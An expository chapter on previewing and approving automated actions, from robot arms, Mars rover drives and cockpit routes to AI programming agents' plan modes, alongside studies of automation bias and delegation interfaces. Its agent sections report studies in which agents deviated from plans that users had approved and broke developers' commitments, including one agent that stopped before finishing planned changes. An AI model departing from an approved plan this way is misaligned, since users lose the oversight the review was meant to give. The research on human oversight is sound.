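When the robot is in the same room, the preview must show a three-dimensional movement clearly enough for someone to judge it. Rosen and colleagues built a system for a headset that overlays graphics on the wearer's view of the real world. The wearer sets a goal for the robot's hand with gestures and says "plan". A trail of virtual arms then appears along the path the real arm would take. If the path looks acceptable, the wearer says "move". Otherwise they ask for another path or change the goal.

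In a test of the display, 32 people saw 14 recorded arm movements over a table of blocks and had to identify the half that would have hit a block. With the headset, they judged 76% of the movements correctly and took 12.0 seconds per movement on average. With the same trail of arms on an ordinary monitor, where they changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard, they judged 66% correctly and took 19.4 seconds. In a third condition, they had no preview and watched the real arm move, pressing a stop button if they expected a collision. Their accuracy was 60%.

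None of these results is impressive, since guessing would have given 50% and people misjudged about one movement in four even with the headset. The preview on the monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm with a finger on the stop button, although everybody did that condition first, when they had the least practice. Many participants found it cumbersome to move around the virtual scene with a mouse, whereas with the headset they could walk around the table. A designer who adds a preview should test whether people can spot errors in it, because the same information can be much more useful in one form than in another.

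### Planning a drive on Mars

Mars is too far away for anyone to correct a rover's drive as it happens, and a mistake may be permanent. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Robotic missions therefore depend on carefully scripted and validated command sequences, which mission control sends at intervals and the robot executes by itself, as Fong, Rochlis Zumbado and colleagues (2013) explain in *Space Telerobotics*.

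To plan a drive, specialists called rover drivers study images from orbit and from the rover's cameras. They lay out a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, and run the commands in a simulation. After reviewing the result, they send the commands to the rover through NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large radio antennas on Earth. The rover then drives the route on its own.

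In December 2025, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, planned a drive for the Perseverance rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers gave the model high-resolution images from orbit and terrain slope data. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

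The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's *digital twin*, a virtual replica of the rover. They verified more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves. Ground-level images, which the model had not been given, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route there. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later.

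JPL says the AI planned the route "without the input of human route planners". This seems to describe the model's draft, since, according to Anthropic, people changed the plan before sending it to Mars. The changes were minor, but they show why the team needed both checks, because a simulation can test a route only against the terrain in its data, and the drivers had better information about that corridor than the model. Reviewers are much more useful when they can consult evidence that the planner did not have.

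The engineers estimate that the model will halve the time needed to plan a route. Two successful drives are not enough to confirm that, and both organisations have an interest in presenting the project well. Reviewing a route also takes time, so the saving will depend partly on how closely the drivers continue to check the routes.

The preview of a Mars drive does not fix the rover's exact path, because Perseverance can steer around obstacles between waypoints. JPL published a map showing both the planned and actual routes. Allowing this departure is sensible because the rover can detect rocks that an image from orbit may not show, and the waypoints limit how far it can stray. The people who approve such a drive need to know that they are approving a range of possible paths rather than an exact track.

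### Comparing two routes in the cockpit

An airliner's flight management computer stores the route as a list of waypoints and guides the aircraft along it. Pilots often change the list in flight, for instance when air traffic control offers a shortcut. On Boeing aircraft, editing the list creates a modified route, which the map shows as a dashed white line while the active route remains a solid magenta line. The page with the list changes its title from "ACT" to "MOD" and gives the course and distance for each leg. The aircraft keeps following the active route until a pilot presses the execute key, and pilots can also erase the modification. Airbus aircraft work similarly, with a temporary route in dashed yellow beside the active one in green.

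Showing the old and new routes together makes many errors obvious. A shortcut to a waypoint ahead should cut a corner. If the dashed line turns back or heads off to one side, the pilot has probably chosen the wrong waypoint, perhaps one with a similar name, and can notice this without remembering coordinates. Showing only the new route would be less useful, because the pilot would have to recall the old one to judge the change.

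The comparison helps only if pilots look at it before they press the key. The crew of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 had executed a route to the wrong radio beacon. The lines also show only the path over the ground, so the crew has to check the altitudes too, because a route that looks reasonable on the map can still be too low to clear a mountain.

### Marking a cut before surgery

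For a robot-assisted knee replacement, software commonly builds a three-dimensional model of the bones from a CT scan. The surgeon places a virtual implant on the model and adjusts its size, position and angle. The display shows how much bone the robot would remove and whether the implant would stick out past the edge of the bone. However, the patient is not in the same position on the operating table as in the scan.

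The system then has to match the scan to the patient, a step known as *registration*. In a typical procedure, the surgeon fixes trackers to the bones and touches a series of points on their surface with a tracked probe. The computer finds the position in which the scanned bone best fits those points. To check the match, the surgeon touches more points and sees whether the screen shows the probe on the bone's surface. If the probe appears above or inside the bone, the match is wrong, and even a perfect plan would put the cut in the wrong place. With a rotation error of one degree, a point 100 mm from the centre of rotation is off by about 1.7 mm.

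Once the match is good enough, the robot can begin. Some robots mill the bone themselves along the planned path. With others, the surgeon moves the saw and the robot keeps it within the planned boundaries.

In Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, a robot removes tissue with a jet of salt water. An old scan is acceptable for planning work on bone, which keeps its shape, but the prostate is soft and changes shape when an instrument or ultrasound probe presses on it. The surgeon therefore plans the cut on live ultrasound images, with the instruments already in place. The surgeon marks the outline and depth of the tissue to remove, leaving out areas important for continence and ejaculation. The system displays the planned outline over the ultrasound image so that the surgeon can correct it before starting the jet. Planning on live images avoids having to match an old scan to tissue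 that has since moved, but the surgeon has to plan during the operation.

### How previews mislead

Errors in a preview grow when each simulated action starts where the last one ended. In 2007, Hambuchen and colleagues controlled a robot called Centaur with commands relative to its own position, such as driving 10 m ahead. Centaur counted a drive as complete once it was close enough to the target position and heading, so nobody could know its exact final heading in advance. The preview of the next drive depended on that heading. For example, an error of five degrees at the start of a 50 m drive would put the robot more than 4 m to one side at the end. The uncertainty grew so fast that the supervisor could not queue several commands.

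The team gave Centaur each destination as a fixed place on the map, so an error in one drive no longer shifted the next target. Another robot, K-10, accepted only relative commands, so its supervisor had to send them one at a time, and K-10 often stood idle for the full ten-second delay. This was slow, but it was better than relying on a long preview that was probably wrong.

Stale or misplaced data are harder to notice, because the picture looks as sharp as a correct one. Rosen and colleagues found that their headset's overlay drifted by several centimetres over a long period of use, enough to make an arm appear to clear a block that it would hit. Drawing the arm's present position as well as its future path would let the wearer see whether the overlay still lined up with the real arm.

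The machine also needs protection that does not depend on the preview. In the 2011 field test, the system sometimes had a rock sample's location slightly wrong, so a robot reaching for it could have driven its arm into the ground. Limits on the force that the robot's joints could exert kept the arm safe.

A correct preview can still hide a problem. A view from one camera may make a robot's hand seem to touch an object that is well behind it. A display that traces only the hand won't show a collision at the elbow. A wrong waypoint may lie beyond the edge of a pilot's map screen. Designers can offer several viewpoints, but the computer should also check every part of the machine along the whole path and mark any collision it finds. The supervisor can then focus on hazards missing from the computer's map.

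## Previewing what an AI agent will do

An AI agent works mostly with files, commands and online accounts, so previewing its work does not require a simulated arm or a map. Programmers previewed this kind of work long before agents existed, and some of their methods are exact. An agent's written plan is much less exact, because it describes work the model has not done yet.

### Diffs, dry runs and saved plans

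The most common preview in software is a *diff*, a list of the lines that a change would add to a file or remove from it. If a programmer raises a price from 40 to 45, the diff shows the old line with a minus sign and the new line with a plus sign. The diff shows exactly how the file would change, but the reader still has to work out what the change will do when the program runs.

A *dry run* shows what a command would do without changing anything. For a command that deletes old log files, the dry run would print the names of those files. When the user then runs the command for real, the command usually compiles the list again, so it also deletes any file that has become old enough in the meantime.

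Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers, databases and other infrastructure, compares the user's description of what should exist with its record of what does exist, then lists everything it would create, change or destroy. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows how to save that list, review it and apply it later, so that Terraform carries out the actions the user reviewed. Terraform applies a saved plan without another approval prompt, because HashiCorp treats supplying the file as approval. Geeklogbook's *why you should use the out option with terraform plan* quotes the warning users get if they don't save the plan, which is that Terraform "can't guarantee to take exactly these actions" later.

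A saved plan also needs protection against changes made after the review. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each new version of Terraform's record has a higher serial number than the last, and a saved plan includes the number of the version it was based on. If that number differs from the current record's, Terraform refuses to apply the plan and the user has to make a new one. Another forum answer, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, notes that this can happen even when nothing important has changed. Making a new plan unnecessarily is a minor inconvenience compared with running an outdated one. A more serious gap is that the serial number covers only Terraform's own record, so the check would not detect that somebody had deleted a server by hand on the cloud provider's website.

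Terraform's saved plan comes close to a binding plan, although applying it can still fail partway, for instance if the provider rejects a request.

### Why an agent's plan is only a forecast

Suppose an agent's plan includes the step "make the login page remember the user's email address". The model still has to decide where to store the address, for how long, and what to do on a shared computer. The plan is only one of many texts that influence these decisions, along with file contents, error messages and the model's own earlier notes. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such plans are only advisory, because the software that runs the agent has no mechanism to enforce them.

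Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents follow a plan in 16,991 runs (21,120 in the final version of the paper). In each run, SWE-agent, an open-source programming agent, used one of four models to try to fix a real bug. Its standard instructions gave a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers also tested the agent with no plan and with six variations that left out, added, reordered or repeated phases.

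Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions. The first is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and the second is the share that it carried out in the right order. The third falls below 1 if the agent added phases of its own. For example, an agent that found the code, patched it and submitted the result without testing would score 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing, for an overall score of 0.63. Under the standard plan, average scores ranged from about 0.72 to 0.92, depending on the model and on whether the run fixed the bug.

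Some of these departures were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. In other cases, an agent following the plan wrote a faulty test and kept failing it, whereas the same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs overall without the standard plan.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents performed worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Part of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which got stuck issuing malformed commands in 349 cases when the reproduction phase was removed. This reflects that model's fragility more than the effect of planning. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models.

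The plan in this study was a general procedure that no user had approved for a particular task. All four models are also well behind today's best. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) also found some kind of behavioural drift in 86% of ordinary runs on one set of programming tasks and 78% on another, but it counts going back and forth between actions as drift, as well as violating the plan. These figures are good evidence that agents depart from their instructions, but they do not measure how often an agent breaks a plan that its user has just read and accepted.

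A designer can make some agent previews binding by having the agent do the work before the user approves it. If the agent edits a separate copy of the project, the user can review the diff, and ordinary software can then apply exactly those lines. An agent can also draft an email in full before the user approves it. However, the user sees nothing until the agent has finished the draft, and by then it may have spent an hour on the wrong idea. It makes sense to use a written plan to agree on the direction and a binding preview for the final result.

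### When the files or web pages change

An agent's written plan can go out of date while it waits for approval. If files have changed, a tool can detect this in much the same way that Terraform detects an outdated plan. During planning, the tool stores a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. It calculates the code again before the agent makes its first change. If the two codes differ, the agent has to reread the file and revise the plan if necessary.

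Web pages are harder to check this way. They seldom have a reliable version number, and their contents may change with every visit because of advertisements or personal recommendations, so comparing whole pages would often raise false alarms. It is better to record the few facts the approval depended on and check them just before the agent commits. If a user approved a flight at £180 and the checkout page shows £240, the agent should stop and ask, even if the flight is the same.

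### How plan mode works

Several programming agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, have a *plan mode*, in which the agent writes a plan for the user to review before it changes anything. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The user asks for a change, such as a new button.
2. The agent explores the project. It reads related files, looks for other code that depends on them, and may run commands to trace how data moves through the program.
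3. The agent drafts a plan that names the files it intends to modify and explains how.
4. The user reads the plan and asks for revisions, usually by chat. Some tools also let the user edit the text directly.
5. The user accepts the plan, and the agent starts work.

The main benefit is that the user can easily correct a misunderstanding at the fourth step. If the agent was going to erase deleted items and the user wanted them to go to a trash folder, the user can correct the plan in one sentence. After the agent has finished, the same correction could require changes to the database, the server and every screen that shows a list.

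A preview can prevent a mistake only if the user notices it. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, from interns to people with more than ten years' experience. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One had stopped reading properly because the agent asked for confirmation so often, and described the habit as "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

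Some of this rubber-stamping was a reasonable way to save time. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the resulting code line by line, and others accepted plans because they could easily reverse the work. But another barely looked at the finished code because the plan had already described it. This is risky, since the agent may not have followed the plan. Another practitioner skipped a section of a plan and later concluded that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

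Careful reading would not have caught every problem either. One plan relied on a connection that the company's network did not allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, and a reader could not tell from the plan that the agent had never looked there.

### Trust in plausible plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. They analysed results from 248 people recruited online who completed six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the other half had to accept it as it was. Within each half, some people reviewed each action as the agent carried out the plan, while the rest let it run. Before execution, everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

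Experts had judged three of the original plans flawed and three correct. The table shows how many of the people who could not edit the plans trusted each one, and how often the agent got the right result when it ran without further help.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Right result, plan fixed | Right result, plan editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% |
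| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Changing a weekday alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Booking return flights | Correct | 86% | 98% | 92% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as much as the correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look reliable. The experts' labels are a rather harsh test of that trust, and results are a better one, because the credit card plan labelled "flawed" usually worked. More than four in five people trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and about as many trusted the plan for Japan, which almost never did.

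These two plans failed for different reasons. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this system-specific rule, but people could easily forget it. The plan for Japan contained no error. The agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading the plan. Reviewing each action raised the success rate for the Japan plan to over 20%.

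Letting people edit the plans did not help much, although 104 of the 121 people who could do so edited at least one. On average, editing improved the flawed currency plan but lowered the quality of the TV repair plan and of all three correct plans. It made a statistically significant difference to the final results in only two tasks: it corrected a few of the currency exchanges but caused more mistakes with the alarm. People who could edit also reported more mental demand and frustration. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is so old that its failure rates have little bearing on current agents. The result about human readers is less likely to be out of date, especially as newer models write more convincing plans.

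A high approval rate can be similarly hard to interpret in a workplace. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system that the software company Atlassian deployed internally. HULA reads a description of a programming task, picks the files to change and writes a plan for each. An engineer can edit the list of files and the plans before approving them, and then reviews the code.

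At Atlassian, HULA produced plans for 527 of 663 real tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. HULA then generated code for 376 tasks. Engineers submitted the code for 95 of these to their colleagues for review, and 56 changes made it into the product, about one for every eight approved plans. In a survey, 41% of respondents agreed that the plans accurately matched the task descriptions.

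The approval rate is clearly a poor guide to whether the work will be useful, but this does not prove that engineers approved bad plans. They may have corrected the plans first, and good plans can still lead to poor code. An engineer also has little to lose by approving a doubtful plan when the code will get its own review.

Tests without human help suggest that short task descriptions are one reason for the low yield. HULA found an average of 86% of the files that needed changing on a public set of programming tasks, but only 30% on Atlassian's own tasks, where the typical description was about a quarter as long. Today's models are far stronger, but they still can't use information that nobody wrote down.

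### Waypoint's structured plan

Felder and colleagues used their interviews to design Waypoint, an extension for a code editor that replaces the usual long block of chat text with a structured plan. It starts with the expected result, what the plan leaves out, and which code and documents the agent could and could not inspect. The agent then has to list its assumptions and label the support for each one:

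- evidence in the project, with the file named
- a claim from a named outside source
- a test that the agent will run later
- nothing, in which case the plan must state what happens if the assumption is wrong

The plan lists important design decisions with the reasons for each and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with pass-or-fail criteria. If a command can check a criterion, the plan gives the command and the expected result. Otherwise, it marks the criterion for a person to judge. Details that only the agent needs are collapsed until the reader opens them.

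The user can comment on any passage, edit it, reject an assumption or decision, and add or remove criteria. The agent then produces a new version that shows the changes. Waypoint treats assumptions as accepted unless the user rejects them, because a button for each one might have recreated the routine clicking that the interviewees described. The drawback is that an unread assumption looks the same as one the user has checked.

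The researchers compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Each of 16 developers planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. The features would let users recover deleted bookmarks and arrange lists in their own order. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and plan mode for the other, with the same agent and model. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks. Developers stopped planning when they were ready to accept the plan, and agents later implemented all 32 plans without human help.

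| Measure | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to review and revise | 18.0 min | 8.2 min |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Requests to correct or add required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Reported control (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
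| Developers' commitments that the agent kept | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Mean number of test cases the agent added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Mean time to implement | 21.7 min | 15.0 min |
| Mean cost to implement | $4.15 | $3.29 |

Waypoint more than doubled the review time, which includes the time the agent spent on revisions. There were 21 revision rounds with each tool, but with Waypoint developers asked for more in each round and focused more on what the software should do and how to check it. Fifteen of the 16 found it easier to give feedback in Waypoint. Reviews remained patchy, though, and in seven of the 32 sessions nobody made any requests or comments.

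The developers' greater willingness to proceed is harder to interpret. They felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Felder and colleagues argue that a reviewer can have good grounds for approving a plan without understanding the whole project. This is reasonable, but the plans contained no planted errors, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. A well-organised plan might simply be more persuasive, as in the experiment by He and colleagues.

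The researchers checked whether agents kept 51 commitments that developers had added while reviewing the plans. The agents kept 42. Six of the seven broken commitments in ordinary plan mode concerned planned tests, a final check, or doing the work in small increments. In the seventh, a developer had asked for one shared piece of code so that the agent would not have to change 83 places separately. The agent created the shared code but used it in only one place and made separate changes across 34 files. Waypoint's agents broke two commitments, once by leaving out part of the interface and once by using a method that the plan had explicitly ruled out.

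Something other than the review may explain Waypoint's better record. Its instructions also required the agent to check each criterion during the work and record the evidence, which ordinary plan mode did not do. The two groups of commitments also differed, and some developers contributed several. The comparison supports Waypoint as a whole but does not show which part helped.

All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, regardless of the tool used, as did 16 more that the researchers produced without a plan. These results partly reflect the limits of the tests, which did not cover what appears on the screen. One implementation from ordinary plan mode passed even though the agent had stopped before making the planned web and mobile changes. Planning may add little for small, well-specified features, and several developers said they would use Waypoint only for larger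 or riskier work.

### What an agent's preview should show

If a shop owner asks an agent to move the customer list to a new mailing service and close the old account, a useful preview would show the agent's assumptions, the steps it cannot undo, the files and accounts it will touch, and the tests that will show whether it succeeded. The evidence is stronger for some of these items than for others.

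The agent might assume that everyone on the list has agreed to receive advertising. The owner may know that this is false, but can correct the assumption only if the preview mentions it. The interviews give good reasons for listing assumptions, and developers felt better able to judge them in Waypoint. There is no direct evidence yet that people catch more false assumptions when the preview lists them.

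Closing the old account could destroy its records, so the preview should set this step apart. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends requiring approval for actions that people cannot cleanly undo. This is a vendor's advice, and none of the experiments above tested whether marking such steps makes people read them more carefully. Marking them seems likely to help, since the practitioners who skimmed plans often did so because they could reverse the work.

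The preview should list the files and accounts the agent will use, which here are the customer list, both mailing services and any payment card. HULA's results show that an agent's first list of files can be badly incomplete. However, a designer can make this part of the plan binding by giving the agent access only to what is on the approved list and making it ask for anything else. None of these studies involved real accounts, so the recommendation to list them is based only on reasoning.

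Tests of success have the most support. Here, the agent could compare the number of customers in the two services and send the owner a trial message before it closes anything. With Waypoint, developers asked for more checks, agents wrote more tests, and fewer commitments went unmet, though the study does not show how much of this was due to the criteria rather than the rest of the design. Some criteria also need a person's judgement, as 49 of the 210 in the Waypoint plans did. The agents marked the other 161 as complete themselves, but an agent that has misunderstood a request can easily write a test that its mistaken work passes. The owner should therefore choose the most important tests, or at least read them before accepting the plan.

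## Choosing among proposed actions

A pilot who meets a line of thunderstorms could fly north of it, south of it or back to the airport. A preview can show where each route leads, but somebody still has to pick one. The designer of the pilot's screen can influence that choice in at least five ways:

- how many routes the screen shows
- whether the pilot or the computer draws them
- whether the computer recommends one
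- whether the pilot forms a view before seeing the computer's
- whether the pilot can edit a route before accepting it

Having more routes makes it more likely that one of them is good, but comparing them takes longer. A computer can search a huge number of routes for the one that burns the least fuel, while a pilot who draws a route by hand has to look closely at the weather along it. Asking the pilot to commit to a view first keeps that view independent but adds some delay. Editing lets the pilot add knowledge that the computer lacks, but people can also make a sound plan worse, as they did in the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues.

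The main danger at this step is automation bias, which takes two forms. A person may follow a bad suggestion even though the screen shows evidence against it, or they may miss a danger or a better option because the computer did not flag it. The second form is harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### How a suggested route changes a pilot's choice

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how much a computer should help people choose an action. They randomly assigned 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours, to one of three versions of a planning program. In the first version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on waypoints, and the computer calculated the fuel, time and best altitudes. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask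 for the shortest route that met them. In the third, the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case opened. Every pilot dealt with the same four storms.

At the first storm, all 30 pilots went north. In each group that could get a suggestion, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten who had to draw their own route chose that one, and six stayed further away. Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to the process of drawing. To plan the route leg by leg, pilots had to zoom in on the point where the path turned south, and there they could easily see how little room the forecast left. Pilots given a finished route mostly looked at the national map and decided that the route seemed fine. The suggestion had already changed what pilots looked at, but it did no harm here because all of these routes were reasonable.

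Suggestions helped pilots at the second storm. Four of the ten pilots without suggestions flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 flew north.

For the third storm, the researchers chose a case in which the program's suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The program, which treated the weather forecast as certain, proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this path, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who saw the suggestion immediately.

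*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues) describes this as one design leading four times as many pilots to accept a poor change. That ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten. On a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The evidence for a real effect is stronger than this figure suggests, because the first storm showed a much clearer shift towards the computer's route. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) extended the comparison to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own assessment can affect how they read the situation, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

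Nine of the ten pilots who saw the poor suggestion immediately also worked out at least one quite different route, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route but rejected it solely because the forecast gave moderate turbulence for the last third of the flight. They then accepted the computer's route without asking whether the storms on either side of it might move. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better. So the pilots treated the suggestion as a default and held the alternative to a test that they did not apply to the computer's route.

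The pilots did consider alternatives, so "stay alert and consider alternatives" is rather weak advice. Removing the computer's suggestions isn't clearly better either. One pilot without them chose the same bad route by deciding on each waypoint separately, and another flew around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues propose that the computer should show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

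The fourth storm illustrates one reason to let people edit options or draw their own even when the computer's are sound. A southern detour used about 2% more fuel than a northern one, but the storm was drifting north. A third of the pilots thought the extra safety of the southern route was worth the fuel. That judgment could not be called objectively wrong, and the pilots could not have acted on it with a tool that offered only the most efficient route.

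Airlines now use suggestions like these. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions made by Flyways, an AI route-planning program, in a six-month trial that began in 2020. Flyways sends its alerts while the dispatcher is working on a route, so the dispatcher may already have formed a view, which could help explain why they turned down about two-thirds of the suggestions. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether they were right to turn those down.

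### When automation moves from informing to choosing

A computer can help with a decision without suggesting an action, for instance by collecting weather data and marking dangerous areas. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each testing at least two degrees of automation, compared this kind of help with automation that also selects the action. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise its result with a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall", meaning that more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails.

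For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results. A value of 1 means every step up in automation brought an improvement, −1 means every step brought a decline, and 0 means no consistent relationship. The average was 0.51 for performance in normal operation and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over. Awareness of what the system was doing also fell as automation increased, with an average of −0.29, though four of the 11 experiments that measured it found no effect and two found the opposite.

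The pattern was stronger in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, with averages of 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they need to choose for themselves, and stop when the machine chooses for them. But the −0.90 average is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

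The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, so it is unclear whether professionals behave the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this with licensed crews in a nuclear control-room simulator, where a computerised system helped them carry out procedures at different degrees of automation. They found no loss of awareness or performance when a fault occurred, and concluded that the tree analogy is of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues object that the fault was in a valve, while the automation kept working. One would not expect a system that helps people manage faults to make them worse at it. They add that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

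*The Harder They Fall*, the reply by Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), maintained their sceptical conclusions. The objection about the valve is strong, because the meta-analysis is about what happens when the aid itself fails. But the objection does not supply the missing evidence from real workplaces, where Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. For now, a designer who expects people to take over from a failed system has some reason to keep them choosing actions, even if a machine would usually choose better.

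### Picking a robot's actions

A person directing a robot arm can steer every movement, or choose an action and leave the movements to software. *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012) compared four ways of dividing this work. In the study, 48 people with little experience of robots used a mouse and a view from the robot's sensors to pick up household objects from cluttered tables and a shelf. Each person used one method and had ten minutes per scene. The averages below are adjusted for video-game experience, which also improved performance.

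| What the person did | What the robot did | Objects grasped in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dragged the gripper all the way | Followed the mouse | 3.7 |
| Placed a virtual gripper, then approved each move | Moved in a straight line | 3.1 |
| Placed a virtual gripper at the final grasp | Planned a path that avoided collisions | 6.2 |
| Picked a suggested grasp, adjusting it if necessary | Suggested grasps, then planned a path | 6.1 |

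Letting the robot plan the path produced the large gain, even though the path planner made mistakes, including seven serious collisions. Suggesting grasps as well brought no further improvement, and people did better on the shelf when they placed the grasp themselves.

Leeper and colleagues think misplaced trust is part of the reason. The robot coloured a grasp green if the arm could reach it without hitting anything, but it did not check whether the object would stay in the gripper. Some operators took green to mean that the whole grasp was sound. One admitted that "because I trusted the grasp planner so much I executed without fully verifying". Others trusted the suggestions too little and turned a good grasp into a bad one by adjusting it. A label such as "reachable, grip not checked" might have helped with both problems, because operators who know what the software has checked can concentrate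 on the rest.

In *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021), Senft, Hagenow and colleagues tested the choice of actions more directly. Eighteen engineering students with some programming experience but little experience with robots controlled a robot arm over a video call. They had up to 15 minutes with each of three interfaces to move boxes, loosen screws, look inside a particular drawer and wipe a surface. With the first interface, they typed in coordinates and angles for the robot's hand. With the second, they clicked on an object and picked one action, such as "loosen" or "pull". With the third, they could mark several objects on the video, queue actions for all of them and check the resulting list before starting.

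Both action-based interfaces beat typed coordinates on tasks completed, workload and ease of use. They scored around 80 out of 100 for usability and only 11 and 14 out of 100 for workload. Queueing actions did not improve any of these results over picking them one at a time, but 14 of the 18 students preferred it. It also let the robot work unattended for an average of 26 seconds longer per stretch. Some students who picked single actions lost track of which of the four screws they had done, and loosened one twice or not at all. A visible list makes these mistakes less likely.

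This is good evidence for choosing actions over steering, at least for people who are new to robots and have simple tasks. The main limit of choosing from a menu is that the user has no action to pick when the robot needs to do something the programmers did not anticipate. Senft and colleagues consider it hard to let users define new actions, because users would have to specify details such as how much the arm should give way when it touches something.

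### Delegating with a playbook

A fixed menu also gives the supervisor only one level of detail. *Delegation interfaces* let the supervisor decide how much to specify each time. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes one based on a sports team's playbook. The players already know the moves in each play, so the captain can call one with a single word instead of a long explanation.

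For this, the supervisor and the software need a shared model of the work that breaks each large task into smaller ones. A play called "search the road", for example, might consist of sending a drone ahead, driving two ground vehicles to a checkpoint, inspecting suspicious objects and reporting back. A supervisor in a hurry can name the play and the road and let the software decide the rest. A supervisor with more time can also choose the vehicles, forbid a particular street, or specify that avoiding detection is more important than speed, and the software then decides only what the supervisor hasn't.

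*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) applied the idea to an interface for controlling several military robots. The operator starts from a mission template, such as reconnaissance or surveillance. The template marks which details the operator must supply and which the automation could supply. Once the mission begins, the same panel shows the status of each robot.

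A playbook leaves less room than a list of finished options for the pull toward the computer's suggestion that Layton and colleagues observed, because the person states what they want before the computer proposes how to do it. It doesn't remove the pull altogether, because a supervisor who always accepts the standard version of a play is still relying on a default that somebody else wrote, perhaps for a different situation.

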